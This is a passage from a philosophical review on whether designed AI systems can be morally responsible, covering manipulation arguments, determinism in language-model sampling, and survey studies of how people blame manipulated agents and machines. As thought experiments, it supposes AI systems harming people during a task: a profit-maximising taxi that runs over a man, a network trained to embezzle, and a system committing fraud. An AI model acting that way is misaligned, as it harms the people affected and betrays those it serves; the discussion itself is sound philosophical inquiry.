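*Mele's Digital Zygote* (Søgaard and Stamatiou, 2025) replaces Diana with an ordinary programmer and Ernie with a network of 80 billion weights. The programmer trains the network because she wants it to bring about a certain event some day, and thirty years later an input makes it do so. Søgaard and Stamatiou think the story no longer works as Mele's did. To have Diana's control, the programmer would need to know how the network would respond to the whole range of inputs it might receive, and how those inputs would change over the years. Because the starting weights and the order of the training examples are random, her training could have produced any of an enormous number of networks, all too complex for her to understand.

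Søgaard and Stamatiou also describe three developers with different degrees of control. The first trains a network with good intentions, but after thirty days of happy users, the network commits a blameworthy act. The second trains a network hoping it will commit that act. The third sets a network's weights one by one so that it will commit the act at a chosen time. Only the third has anything like Diana's power, and real developers don't work that way. Søgaard and Stamatiou compare the ordinary developer to a mother whose way of raising her child happens to lead to the act.

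They also claim that nobody can separate a network's foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones, so a developer must be responsible for all of them or none. This is too strong. They count an event as foreseeable if most people would give it a high probability under the conditions. A developer who has tested a spam filter on 100,000 messages can foresee that it will block some genuine messages, and at roughly what rate, even though she can't say which ones.

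| Stipulation | Diana and Ernie | A developer and an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | She intends everything Ernie ever does | The developer intends kinds of conduct, such as answering honestly, and seldom a particular act |
| Foresight | She deduces the fire from the laws and the state of the universe | The developer estimates from tests how often the system will behave as intended |
| Determinism | The past and the laws fix everything in Ernie's world | The calculation can repeat exactly, but its inputs come from a world that may not be deterministic |
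| A single act at the start | She assembles one cell and does nothing more | The developer trains in many rounds, and often goes on to instruct, monitor and retrain the system |
| No earlier self | There is no Ernie before she makes the cell | There is no system before the first training, but later training alters a network that already has tendencies |
| Rational capacities | Ernie is sane, informed and ideally self-controlled | The system can work through long tasks, but philosophers dispute whether it has beliefs, aims or moral understanding |

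How well the comparison fits depends partly on what a company does after release. If it keeps the network on its own servers, it can add instructions to every conversation and retrain the network at any time, so it resembles the Diana in Cyr's story who keeps interfering. If it publishes the weights, it can no longer control what the copies do, and in that respect it resembles Mele's Diana.

The later stages of training may look more like what the psychologists did to Sally than like what Diana did. After learning to predict text, a network can write in the voice of a saint or a swindler, and further training makes one character its usual one. But Sally had held her kind values for years and was responsible for having them, whereas a half-trained network has no such values for training to replace. Sally's case would better match a system that had worked with one settled character for a year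 before its owners gave it another.

The stipulation about rational capacities is the hardest for AI systems to satisfy. Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that AI systems could in principle be moral agents, but that existing ones have no mental states, so they cannot act intentionally, and have at most a minimal level of the moral competence required. AI systems have become much better at long and difficult tasks since Semler wrote this in January 2025, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because the dispute is partly about what counts as having a belief or an aim.

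### Repeating, rehearsing and copying

In some ways AI systems fit the philosophers' stories almost literally. A chatbot produces its answer one piece of text at a time. At each step, the network gives every possible next piece a probability, and a program draws one. In ordinary software, this seemingly random draw follows a fixed procedure that starts from a number called a seed, so the same weights, input and seed give the same answer every time under identical conditions. A developer can arrange this exact repetition, but companies often don't keep the conditions identical. For example, a server that handles many requests at once may add up numbers in a different order, and the resulting difference in rounding can change a word.

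Anyone can check this determinism by running the program twice. It covers much less than the determinism in Mele's argument, because in Ernie's universe the past also fixes everything that happens to him, whereas the developer does not fix what customers will type. Whether the draw is really determined also matters little to the system's responsibility. If a company took its seeds from a radioactive source, the answers would be undetermined, but the system would have no more control over the source than Ernie has over an unstable atom in his brain.

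A developer can also test a system in a situation before the system encounters it in use. For example, a company that wants to know whether its system would help Ernie plan his fire can type in his request and read the answer. If the real request later has the same wording, and the seed and conditions are also the same, the system will give the same answer. The company can therefore predict the answer without understanding how the system produces it, whereas Diana worked out what Ernie would do from the state of the universe.

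There are too many possible situations to test them all. If requests differed in only 50 yes-or-no respects, there would be about 1.1 quadrillion of them, and testing a million a second would take more than 35 years. Companies therefore test samples. If 1,000 randomly chosen requests produce no bad answers, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of bad answers is below about 0.3 per cent, as long as real requests resemble the ones she tested. A rate just below that would still mean nearly 3,000 bad answers per million requests. So the developer, like the Diana who knows only the odds, can be confident that the system will act as intended on any one occasion without being confident that it will do so every time.

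AI developers could create a real pair like Ernie and Bernie. Suppose one company trains a system to embezzle, choosing the training examples and random seeds for that purpose. Another company finds the examples, seeds and program and, without knowing what they are for, repeats the training under identical conditions. Because training is also a calculation, the two networks end up with identical weights. If such systems can deserve blame at all, Waller's principle implies that the first deserves less blame than the second for embezzling the same sum in the same way. Someone given one of the systems without being told its origin could not then tell by examining it how much blame it deserved.

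Copying raises another problem for anyone who thinks that an agent's history matters to its responsibility. A company can start ten thousand copies of a trained network at once. Perhaps each copy inherits the history of the training, or perhaps each comes into existence with its character complete. Historical conditions written for human beings don't settle this, because nobody can copy a human character. If the copies keep records of their work, they may also act differently after a year with different customers, for reasons in which the developer had no part.

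### Getting the conduct one wants

Evidence from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, shows how far training can make a model act as its developer intends. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Claude. After a model was trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

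Developers can therefore sometimes get the kind of conduct they want even in situations very unlike the training, but success on one test may not carry over to other situations. They are like a Diana who can make Ernie generally honest but cannot tell whether he will ever burn down a warehouse. If someone thinks Ernie is blameless because Diana's plan succeeded, that reason does not excuse a system that commits fraud after its developers did their best to prevent it. The system might still be blameless because it lacks moral understanding, or because determinism excuses everyone. But as developers get better at producing the conduct they want, more of a system's conduct will resemble Ernie's.

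### Hakli and Mäkelä on engineered characters

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä's *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) argues against robot responsibility without relying on the designer's foresight. Philosophers often say that robots can't be responsible because they lack some capacity, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer, and engineers reply that they will build robots that have it. Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that the engineers succeed, and imagine robots that are conscious, have emotions and reflect critically on their own values. They argue that even these robots might not be responsible, because of how they acquired their characters.

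Hakli and Mäkelä start from Mele's story about Beth, which Cyr adapted. In Mele's version, from his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Beth is a philosopher who is brainwashed into having the values of Ann, a colleague who works twelve hours a day and enjoys almost all of it. Beth now works and reflects just as Ann does, yet Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineering a robot's values is closer to what happened to Beth than to the way Ann acquired her values.

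Beth had values of her own before the brainwashing, and a new robot has none. To cover this difference, Hakli and Mäkelä turn to another of Mele's cases, in which a devil creates an agent with certain values already in place. Like Diana, the devil bypasses nothing, but Mele nevertheless counts a value as compelled if the agent cannot shed it and did not arrange this himself. He extends the point to agents whose values someone engineers after they come into existence but before they have any relevant control over their mental lives, which is a fair description of a network in the later stages of training. The argument then runs as follows:

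1. A robot needs some goal before it can do or learn anything.
2. Its designers supply this goal, and the robot cannot shed it.
3. A value that an agent cannot shed, and did not arrange to be stuck with, is compelled.
4. Compelled values undermine an agent's responsibility for the actions rooted in them.
5. So a robot's responsibility for actions rooted in the supplied goal is undermined.

Their example of a supplied goal is the reward function in reinforcement learning, the formula that scores the results of what a system tries. They think learning doesn't free the robot, because the supplied goal guides what it learns. They contrast the robot with a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he goes through a crisis, gives up almost everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist.

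Hakli and Mäkelä's *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) extends this argument to all robots, arguing that being engineered is part of what a robot is. They admit that learning programs often surprise their programmers, but the argument concerns where a robot's values came from, so it doesn't matter whether anyone predicted how the robot would act on them. They add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they also cannot share responsibility for what a team of people and machines does.

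The claim about the supplied goal is doubtful for many current systems. A reward function scores a network during training, but the finished network usually runs without it. The network keeps the tendencies that the scoring produced, and these need not include a desire for high scores. Similarly, natural selection favored ancestors who had more surviving offspring, yet many people don't want children.

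A robot that acted on an unsheddable goal would differ from Ernie, because Mele stipulated that none of Ernie's unsheddable values helps to motivate A. A compatibilist can therefore excuse the robot and still blame Ernie. If an engineer built a robot that could revise every goal it acted on, the argument about compelled values would not apply to it. Hakli and Mäkelä would then have to rely only on the claim that someone engineered the robot's character. That claim is equally true of Ernie, and hard-line compatibilists already reject it as an excuse.

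### Genes, upbringing and ruthless taxis

A common reply is that nobody chooses their own starting point. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, attribute it to several writers. Parents supply a child's DNA, which serves as hardware and software, and then add instructions through upbringing. If a machine cannot be the source of its acts because others made it, it seems a child cannot be either. Behdadi and Munthe conclude that a condition strict enough to exclude machines for being designed will also exclude people, and that if people can meet the condition, it will be hard to show that machines never could. They mention machines that are only "weakly programmed", which start with rules but can change them through experience and reasoning.

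Hakli and Mäkelä anticipated this reply. They say that the problem is the kind of determination, not determination by outside factors in itself. But they follow Mele in allowing that compulsion can come from something that is not an agent, so they can't rely on the difference that engineers choose a robot's values on purpose, whereas genes have no purposes. They also can't rely on the fact that robots begin with goals they cannot shed, because babies begin with hunger and a dislike of pain, and would learn very little without them.

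Most people can eventually revise much of what they were taught, as the mercenary did. This remaining difference from most machines is real, but it is a difference of degree that engineers could reduce, so it does not support a conclusion about every possible robot. Behdadi and Munthe suggest that anyone who still wants to separate people from machines would do best to require moral competence, but they leave open whether anyone can state such a requirement convincingly.

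Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, give Hakli and Mäkelä a different answer. They imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose only aim on the road is to maximise profit. One dark night it finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping would take time, the passengers are deep in conversation and nobody else is watching, so it runs him over. A human driver who did this for the same reason would be ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber's act also shows a lack of good will, because the taxi has no desire to avoid killing people and would have stopped if its designers had given it one. Whether the act is ruthless doesn't depend on how Tesber came to be that way, just as it wouldn't for a human driver whom evil neuroscientists had made ruthless.

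This is a good answer if blaming Tesber means only judging its conduct ruthless and disapproving of it, the sense of blame Altehenger and colleagues defend. They take no stand on whether the taxi deserves to suffer for what it did, and the dispute about Ernie mostly concerns that kind of desert. People who excuse Sally can accept that she killed her neighbour cruelly. They think she does not deserve blame for the cruelty because it was not her doing, and they can say the same about Tesber.

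### Weak design and evolved systems

Companies and universities are also artificial agents that people set up for a purpose, and many philosophers hold them responsible for what they do. Those who regard design as a kind of covert manipulation therefore have to explain why it excuses a machine but not a company. One explanation is that a company, unlike a machine, acts through human members who make free choices and can depart from what the founders wanted. But Hakli and Mäkelä think a group is unfit to be responsible in its own right because its members never give up control of it.

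Someone who treats design as covert manipulation can make an exception for weak design, which leaves the machine enough freedom to make its own choices. For example, a developer might give a system curiosity and the ability to learn but no loyalty to the company's products. It is hard to say how weak the design would have to be. Ernie's case shows that a design can be weak in one way and strong in another. Diana leaves him able to revise the values that motivate him but determines every act of his life. An AI developer may do the reverse, giving a system values it cannot change while having little control over its particular acts.

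In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that a moral agent must both respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, and that traditional artificial systems cannot meet both requirements at once. Designers can make a machine respond to moral reasons by giving it moral judgements, but the machine then defers to those judgements. A system is autonomous only if no other agent's act is the causal source of what it does, a condition much like Deery and Nahmias's. Designed systems generally fail this condition, though Gudmunsen thinks a few kinds of design might satisfy it.

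Gudmunsen considers evolution the most promising way to meet both requirements. Researchers in the field of artificial life can let simple programs copy themselves with small random changes, so that those best suited to their surroundings leave the most copies. If some of these programs came to care about fair dealing because those that cooperated did better, no designer would have given them that concern. Gudmunsen values such agents partly because they would have a non-human point of view, which people could use to correct biases that all humans share.

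Evolving AI systems helps them meet Gudmunsen's condition only if nobody steers the evolution. If Diana could foresee what would evolve from every possible starting population, she could choose one that would lead to an arsonist, and she would then be the causal source of the fire just as if she had assembled a cell. Real developers lack this foresight, so the systems they evolved might well meet the condition, and the developers could not promise that these systems would behave well.

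Ordinary training falls between evolution and Diana's method. Developers don't choose the weights, but they choose the examples and keep retraining until they like the results. By Deery and Nahmias's test, this readiness to adjust makes the developers a plausible causal source of the conduct they wanted, but not of conduct that surprised them. A system might then be responsible for a fraud that its training failed to prevent, but not for the honesty that its training produced, even if both came from equally careful deliberation.

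Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, is more permissive. Against Hakli and Mäkelä, Gudmunsen argues that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility, but that the theories differ in how much they restrict the designer. The replies to Ernie's case suggest what some of the restrictions would be:

- If Frankfurt is right, developers only have to give the system the right structure of desires, and it does not matter how they do it.
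- If Fischer and Ravizza are right, the system must respond to reasons and must also have taken responsibility for the process that produces its actions.
- If Waller is right, developers reduce the system's responsibility for every act that they effectively intend and intervene to bring about.
- If libertarians are right, some of the system's choices must be undetermined, and drawing seeds from a radioactive source would probably not be enough.

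The first of these would be the easiest to satisfy, since it lets developers aim at exactly the conduct they want. Waller's would be awkward for them, because the more successfully they trained a system to do particular things, the less responsible it would be for doing them.

*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* takes the stricter view that AI systems only exercise authority people have delegated to them, and that responsibility belongs to those who design and delegate. The paper requires a moral agent to have normative understanding and to be accountable, and if AI systems meet neither condition, its conclusion follows. But design alone would not transfer responsibility from a system to its designers. If Blomberg is right that one person can be fully to blame for what another freely does, a company could be fully to blame for a fraud its AI system commits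 without the system being any less to blame.

### Free will without fitness for blame

An AI system might have free will and still not be fit for blame. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that something has free will if it acts on states that work like beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions, meaning that those states make the difference to what it does. To test an AI system, he asks whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as making choices. A chess computer does not qualify, because a fixed rule that takes each position to the next explains its play equally well. A system might qualify if it were too complex for such an explanation to be workable.

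List's account of free will requires alternatives, so he explains how a deterministic program can have them by describing it at two levels. Given the exact state of every bit in the computer, only one action can follow. But we explain what the system did by citing its beliefs and goals, and a vast number of arrangements of bits fit the same beliefs and goals. Some of these arrangements may lead to one action and some to another, so more than one action is possible given the beliefs and goals alone. List thinks this kind of possibility is what matters to free will.

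An incompatibilist will object that Ernie appears to have alternatives only because the description leaves out the details that determine what he does. If we know only that someone has shuffled a pack of cards, any card could be on top, but an ace at the bottom still won't be drawn first. Similarly, an ordinary description of Ernie's beliefs and goals may leave open whether he goes home, but Diana knew the remaining details. List can reply that the sciences of human behaviour explain choices by beliefs and goals, and that the missing details belong to physics. This gives us good reason to describe Ernie as choosing, but it doesn't show that having a choice in this sense is enough for him to deserve blame, and List doesn't claim that it is.

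On List's view, an agent can be predictable and still have free will. His friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant because they know what he likes, and he still chooses it. List does not require consciousness for free will either. None of his conditions concerns where an agent came from, so Ernie meets them, and an AI system designed down to the last detail could too. Semler, who denies that existing systems have mental states, would presumably deny that they have free will even in this sense. List himself does not insist that any current system has it.

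List holds that moral responsibility requires the capacity for moral thinking as well as free will. He finds it plausible that great apes have free will, but they largely lack this further capacity. An AI system could likewise choose between alternatives without understanding that any of them was wrong. Those who accept a historical condition on responsibility will add that requirement too, and only under that condition could the system's having a designer count against its being responsible.

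### Is it manipulative to design a person?

A developer might also do wrong by designing an artificial person, whether or not that person could be responsible for anything. In 2019 Bartek Chomanski argued that it would be wrong to build human-level artificial servants who were content to serve. He conceded that the servants might be autonomous and that building them might do more good than harm, but he objected that their designers would be displaying the vice of manipulativeness. In 2022 Maciej Musiał argued that this objection applies to many kinds of artificial person besides servants, and looked for non-manipulative ways to design them. If Musiał is right about the objection's scope, a company that designed a devoted companion or a tireless scientist might face the same criticism.

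Mele and Cyr doubt that making someone from scratch counts as manipulating them. Chomanski's objection can hold even if they are right, because it concerns the designer's attitude, and people can have a manipulative attitude towards someone who does not exist yet. For example, a couple might have a child only to secure an inheritance, and plan to raise it to be too timid ever to claim a share. Their motive would be disgraceful, but if the child grew up with ordinary self-control and stole from a neighbour, most people would not think the motive made the theft less blameworthy. Likewise, a company could be wrong to build a servant that loved its work, and the servant could still deserve blame for robbing a customer.

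## What people judge about designed humans and robots

Arguments about Ernie and Sally often appeal to what "many people" would say. Philosophers usually base such claims on their own and their colleagues' reactions. Some researchers have instead given similar stories to thousands of members of the public, changing one detail at a time, to find out whether people excuse manipulated and designed agents and which part of the story leads them to do so.

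### Bill and Dr. Z

In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2011) told 240 people about Bill, who hates Mrs White. He thinks calmly about what to do, kills her and has no regrets. Dr. Z, an expert in indoctrination, also wants her dead. Half the participants read that Dr. Z took Bill from an orphanage as a baby and secretly arranged his upbringing so that he would want to kill her. The other half read that another family adopted Bill just before Dr. Z could start, and that Bill came to hate Mrs White by chance. In the second group, 91 per cent agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 36 per cent in the first.

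Incompatibilists would say people excuse the indoctrinated Bill because he has no ultimate control over his values, while many compatibilists would say it is because they suspect the indoctrination has damaged him. To test these explanations, Sripada also asked whether Bill had acted on false information or in ignorance of morality, and whether the killing reflected who he is "deep down inside". People who thought Bill was misinformed, or was acting against his deeper self, were more likely to deny that he acted freely. In Sripada's statistical model, these two judgments accounted for 82 per cent of the effect of Dr. Z's involvement, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance.

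This is the main evidence for the deep self hypothesis, according to which people excuse Bill because they imagine he has deeper, better values than the ones Dr. Z gave him. If the hypothesis is right, a compatibilist can take the soft line on Bill, since determinism does not prevent people from acting on their deepest values. Sripada then gave another 120 people the indoctrination story with an extra paragraph explaining that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and had core values that permitted killing her. This time 66 per cent agreed that he acted of his own free will.

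In *Outsourcing the deep self*, Björnsson objects that two of Sripada's three statements about the deep self mention Dr. Z. One of them is that the real Bill did not truly want to kill Mrs White and did it only because Dr. Z wanted him to. Someone might agree with this because she thinks Dr. Z was the ultimate cause of the killing, which is what worries incompatibilists. Björnsson removed the references to Dr. Z, replaced a statement about Bill's control with one about whether he deserved punishment, and analysed the answers of 301 people. In this version, 43 per cent of the effect of manipulation did not pass through either of Sripada's suspicions. The best-fitting models also reversed Sripada's order of explanation. In these models, people doubted that the killing came from Bill's deep self because they thought he was not fully responsible, or that factors outside his control explained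 what he did.

Björnsson takes this as evidence that ordinary people have incompatibilist leanings. But the most obvious outside factor in the story is Dr. Z, as Björnsson points out, so people may object to one person's control over another rather than to outside causes in general. Participants also held the manipulated Bill responsible on balance, averaging 5.1 out of 7 on the statements about free will, responsibility and punishment, compared with 6.6 for the Bill whom Dr. Z never raised.

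Bill's case also differs from Ernie's. A baby in an orphanage already has a temperament, so readers can suppose that Dr. Z suppressed some part of who Bill was. Ernie had no earlier self for Diana to suppress. For this reason, Sripada expected that people would not judge agents like Ernie to be unfree.

### When somebody else wanted it to happen

In 2013, Adam Feltz tested how the public judges Pereboom's four murder cases. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports that Feltz's participants gave different ratings of freedom, responsibility and blame in all four. They also excused a man much less if a brain tumour had "manipulated" him than if a person had. Cova adds that once Feltz controlled for the manipulator's intention, participants tended to hold the manipulated men responsible.

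Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, examined this effect of intention more closely. In their main story, a government destroys farm machinery and food stores, and hungry factory workers then raid a village and kill people. In one version the government plans the raid, and in the other it causes the shortage by accident. The workers face the same shortage in both and know nothing of any plan. Among 78 participants, the workers' average blame rating was 5.32 when the shortage was accidental and 4.35 when the government had planned the raid.

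In another experiment, with 334 people, the government plans a raid on one village, and the workers attack either that village or a different one on the other side of the country. Participants blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked the chosen village (3.89 against 4.27), although they blamed the government equally in both cases. Someone who accepted Waller's principle would expect this difference in blame for the workers, since the plan succeeds only when they attack the chosen village. But the workers who attacked the other village also received much less blame than workers in the first experiment whose government had no plan. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that De Marco and Cyr were right to expect people to keep excusing someone when the manipulators' plan fails.

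Phillips and Shaw tested whether people blame an agent, such as the workers, less because they heavily blame a third party, such as the government. They used four stories, with 189 participants and then 405. Participants seemed to blame the agent less because they thought the third party had made the agent do it. How wicked they thought the third party was did not explain the difference. A further experiment with 300 people ruled out the possibility that participants imagined a harsher situation when someone had created it on purpose. These results count against the suggestion that people excuse Ernie because they direct all their blame at Diana.

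Murray and Lombrozo separated the elements of manipulation in seven experiments, each with 480 participants. In one story from the first experiment, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops a pill into a cup of coffee far below. The pill makes a businessman want to kill, and he jumps up and knocks over the table, causing a man called Cedric to fall backwards and die. Participants rated the businessman's responsibility at 3.52 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.74 when a pigeon dropped a nut instead and the businessman took the chance to kill Cedric.

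The other experiments added one feature of manipulation at a time. The businessman's rating did not reliably change when a person rather than a pigeon dropped the nut, when the tourist dropped it on purpose, or when the tourist foresaw that the businessman would jump. His rating fell a little if the tourist wanted him to jump, from 5.83 to 5.47 in the cases where the businessman meant to kill Cedric. It fell somewhat more if the tourist also wanted Cedric dead, from 5.44 to 4.87. It fell by far the most when the tourist used the drug to bypass the businessman's own thinking, from 5.42 to 3.63.

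When the businessman meant to kill Cedric, his average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only if the tourist had used the drug. Murray and Lombrozo therefore argue that the two premises of a manipulation argument cannot both be true by ordinary intuitions. People excuse the agent if the manipulator bypasses the agent's thinking. But determinism does not bypass anyone's thinking, so in that case the no-difference premise is false. If the manipulator does not bypass the agent's thinking, people do not excuse the agent, so the other premise is false.

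Murray and Lombrozo also doubt that the smaller effects of the tourist's intentions have much to do with manipulation. People also rated the tourist less responsible when the businessman intended to kill, although the businessman could not have influenced what the tourist had already done. People may hold each of two killers somewhat less responsible when both wanted the death. Only the bypassing clearly affected ratings of the manipulated person more than ratings of the manipulator.

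Diana doesn't bypass anything in Ernie. If Murray and Lombrozo's results carry over to design cases, we would therefore expect people to hold him responsible for the fire, though perhaps slightly less than if nobody had planned it.

### A goddess, an aunt and a wallet

Cova tested this directly. In his first study of design cases, Diane, a goddess who can see the consequences of her actions, creates a zygote that will become a man called Bill. He grows up as rational and self-controlled as anyone else. On his thirtieth birthday, after long deliberation and because of values he deeply holds, he kills his aunt to inherit her money early. In a second version, Diane knows only that there is a 95 per cent chance Bill will kill his aunt. In the control version, Diane decides not to create a different man, and Mary conceives Bill in the ordinary way. Other participants read the same three versions,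 except that instead of killing his aunt, Bill founds a homeless shelter with money he has just inherited from her.

Cova recruited 705 people and analysed the responses of the 532 who passed his comprehension and attention checks. They rated whether it would be fair to hold Bill responsible, whether he deserved blame or praise, and whether he deserved punishment or credit. Cova averaged these ratings into one score from −3 to 3. When Diane was certain what Bill would do, 88 per cent of participants scored him above the midpoint across the killing and the good deed combined, and 86 per cent did so for the killing alone.

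Most people therefore rejected the first premise of Mele's argument, but they held the designed killer less responsible than the ordinary one. The designed killer's average score was 1.90 when Diane was certain and 2.23 when she was 95 per cent sure, compared with 2.73 for the ordinary killer in the control version. Both scores were reliably lower than the ordinary killer's, but Cova found no reliable difference between them. The founder of the shelter scored about the same in all three versions.

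Cova had predicted this difference between the good and the bad deed. Earlier research had found that people more easily believe that someone is good deep down than that he is bad deep down. If the deep self hypothesis is right, learning about Diane should lead people to suspect that the killer is a better man than his act suggests, but it gives them no such reason to doubt that a generous man is good. In a pilot study with 391 people, Cova had found the same pattern using Dr. Z. The indoctrination lowered Bill's score for killing Mrs White from 2.61 to 1.29, but his score for saving her only from 1.44 to 1.31.

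Some results in Cova's first study don't fit the hypothesis. Participants also thought the designed founder's generosity came less from his deep self than the ordinary founder's did, but they held him just as responsible. When Bill killed his aunt, doubts about his deep self explained only part of the drop in his score.

In his second study, Cova replaced murder with a milder act, because murder might make people too angry to attend to the details. Bill finds a wallet containing $500 and either keeps it or returns it. When Diane is certain what he will do, she has worked it out from the laws of nature and the current state of the world. Without that explanation, her foresight might have seemed like a magical power that had nothing to do with determinism. Cova separately varied whether Diane created Bill and whether she was certain what he would do, which gave four versions. When she was not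 certain, there was a 67 per cent chance that he would act as she predicted.

Cova recruited 1,350 people and analysed responses from 1,111. Overall responsibility scores did not differ reliably among the four versions, and 78 per cent of the people who read that Diane designed Bill and was certain how he would act scored him above the midpoint. The mere presence of a goddess who could have intervened might have lowered scores in all four versions, so Cova gave another 255 people a story without one. Bill's average score for keeping the wallet was 1.25 in this story, compared with 0.85 when Diane designed him and was certain how he would act. His scores for returning it did not differ reliably.

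The table gives average responsibility in Cova's two studies, on his scale from −3 to 3. The last column comes from the additional group.

| What Bill does | Designed, act certain | Designed, act only likely | Not designed, act certain | Not designed, act not certain | No goddess in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills his aunt | 1.90 | 2.23 | not tested | 2.73 | not tested |
| Founds a shelter | 1.66 | 1.87 | not tested | 1.82 | not tested |
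| Keeps the wallet | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Returns the wallet | 1.82 | 1.80 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 1.87 |

The difference between good and bad acts was less clear with the wallet. On the single statement that Bill is the one morally responsible for what he did, participants rated the designed man lower for returning the wallet (2.08) than the man Diane did not create (about 2.5). Whether Diane was certain made almost no difference. For keeping the wallet, ratings on that statement did not differ reliably between the four versions. This pattern is the opposite of what the deep self hypothesis predicts, although the story without a goddess again produced the predicted pattern.

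### What happens to the two premises

Cova's results count strongly against the claim that people generally judge someone like Ernie not to be responsible. They fit better with Todd's weaker premise, that Ernie is less blameworthy because of his origin. People held the designed killer less responsible than the ordinary one, and they were slightly more lenient towards the designed man who kept the wallet than towards the man who kept it in a world without a goddess. But Todd's argument also requires determinism to be what reduces the blame, and people also held the killer whose act was only 95 per cent likely less responsible.

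Cova's first study does not quite establish his conclusion that people's reasons for excusing designed agents have nothing to do with determinism. Participants' average agreement that Bill deserves blame for killing his aunt was 1.74 when Diane was certain he would do it, 2.28 when she was 95 per cent sure and 2.76 in the control version, and all three differed reliably. Participants were also more inclined to say that Bill had no control over the killing if it was certain. So certainty may have reduced blame for the murder somewhat, in addition to the effect of design. The second study did not find this effect. Participants blamed the designed man for keeping the wallet about equally whether his act was certain (1.04) or not (1.02). But in every version they thought that keeping the wallet hardly deserved punishment, so there was less blame to reduce.

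A defender of Mele's argument might also doubt that Cova's participants imagined a deterministic world. *Experimental Philosophy and the Problem of Free Will* (2011) reports that people in many cultures reject determinism, and Cova's stories begin by asking readers to imagine a world "just like ours". A reader who thinks our world is not deterministic may therefore have assumed that Bill could have surprised Diane. This is harder to assume in the second study, where Diane deduces Bill's act from the laws of nature.

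People's judgments also depend on how concrete the story is. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, describes a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, and asks whether anyone there can be morally responsible for anything. *Experimental Philosophy and the Problem of Free Will* reports that people tend to say no to abstract questions like this, but tend to hold a particular wrongdoer in a deterministic world responsible. Mele's original story is fairly abstract because he does not say what A is, so people may be reluctant to blame Ernie partly because they have nothing definite to blame him for. But anger at a murder may lead people to overlook a good excuse, so it is not obvious which kind of question gives better evidence.

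Feltz and Millan raised a broader doubt in 2015. They found that many people attribute free will even to someone in a fatalistic universe, and concluded that these people only appear to be compatibilists and will attribute free will no matter what. If so, high scores for the designed Bill would be little evidence of how people judge design. *Why compatibilist intuitions are not mistaken* replies that a compatibilist can consistently accept free will in a fatalistic universe, as long as people there are still the source of their actions. Cova's participants also paid at least some attention to the details, since they gave the designed killer a lower score.

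Cova also uses his results against the no-difference premise. Participants were less likely to think the designed killer acted from his deep self than to think the ordinary killer did, and more likely to think the designed killer's own decisions and desires played no part. He takes this to support a soft-line reply, because people see a difference between designed and ordinary agents that does not depend on determinism.

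But Cova's story states that Bill acts on his deeply held values after long deliberation. A participant who thinks otherwise is judging a different case, and her belief does not show that Ernie differs from Bernie in any way that matters. A survey also cannot refute Mele's own argument for the no-difference premise. However, the answers do undermine the use of her leniency as evidence for the first premise. If she excuses Bill because she thinks the killing was not really his own doing, she has not judged someone like Ernie, whose act is his own in every way compatibilists require.

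The closest match to Ernie and Bernie in Cova's studies is a pair of men who keep the wallet. Diane created one and only watched the other's conception, but she deduced with certainty that each would keep it. Their scores were 0.85 and 0.92, as we would expect if people accepted the no-difference premise and thought both men were responsible. Fischer reaches the same two conclusions by starting from John and Mary.

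### Blaming machines

People are quite willing to blame machines, yet Sripada and incompatibilists treat a robot as the obvious example of something that does not act freely. Sripada added a paragraph telling readers that Bill "is not a robot who simply does as others instruct", and incompatibilists compare Ernie to a robot.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), which examines how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving generative AI, reviews several experiments on how people blame machines. In one, participants read stories based on well-publicised AI failures. They judged the AI's actions more wrong when the story described a moral violation, but did not judge the organisation, programmers or users behind it more harshly. In another, participants blamed a human being, a group and an AI-driven robot to a fairly similar degree, and attributed similar mental states to all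 three. People who blame a machine may still expect someone else to pay. When researchers asked who was responsible for harm caused by machines, respondents named both developers and users, and expected developers to pay more.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* compares how mock jurors allocate fault when the AI can receive some of it and when it cannot. If jurors have to divide a fixed total of fault, taking the AI off the list forces them to give its share to someone else. One worry is that the nearest human operator will then get too much of the blame, which Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". But a person's share can go up without anyone thinking she behaved worse, so a large share for the developer would not show that people excuse the AI because someone designed it.

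*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) comes closer to the question about designers. About 135 people rated an AI system and a human involved in the same events, and only some participants read a version that included the AI's developer. Adding the developer did not reliably change how much people blamed the AI, how far they thought it had caused the outcome, or how far they thought it could have foreseen the outcome. It slightly changed some ratings of the human, but not how much people blamed that person.

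This suggests that people do not blame an AI less just because they are reminded that somebody made it. But a developer who merely appears in a story is more like John and Mary than like Diana. In an experiment that matched Ernie's case, participants would read about an AI system that commits a fraud. Half would read that its developer trained it in order to bring about this fraud, and the other half would read about an identical system whose developer had no such aim.

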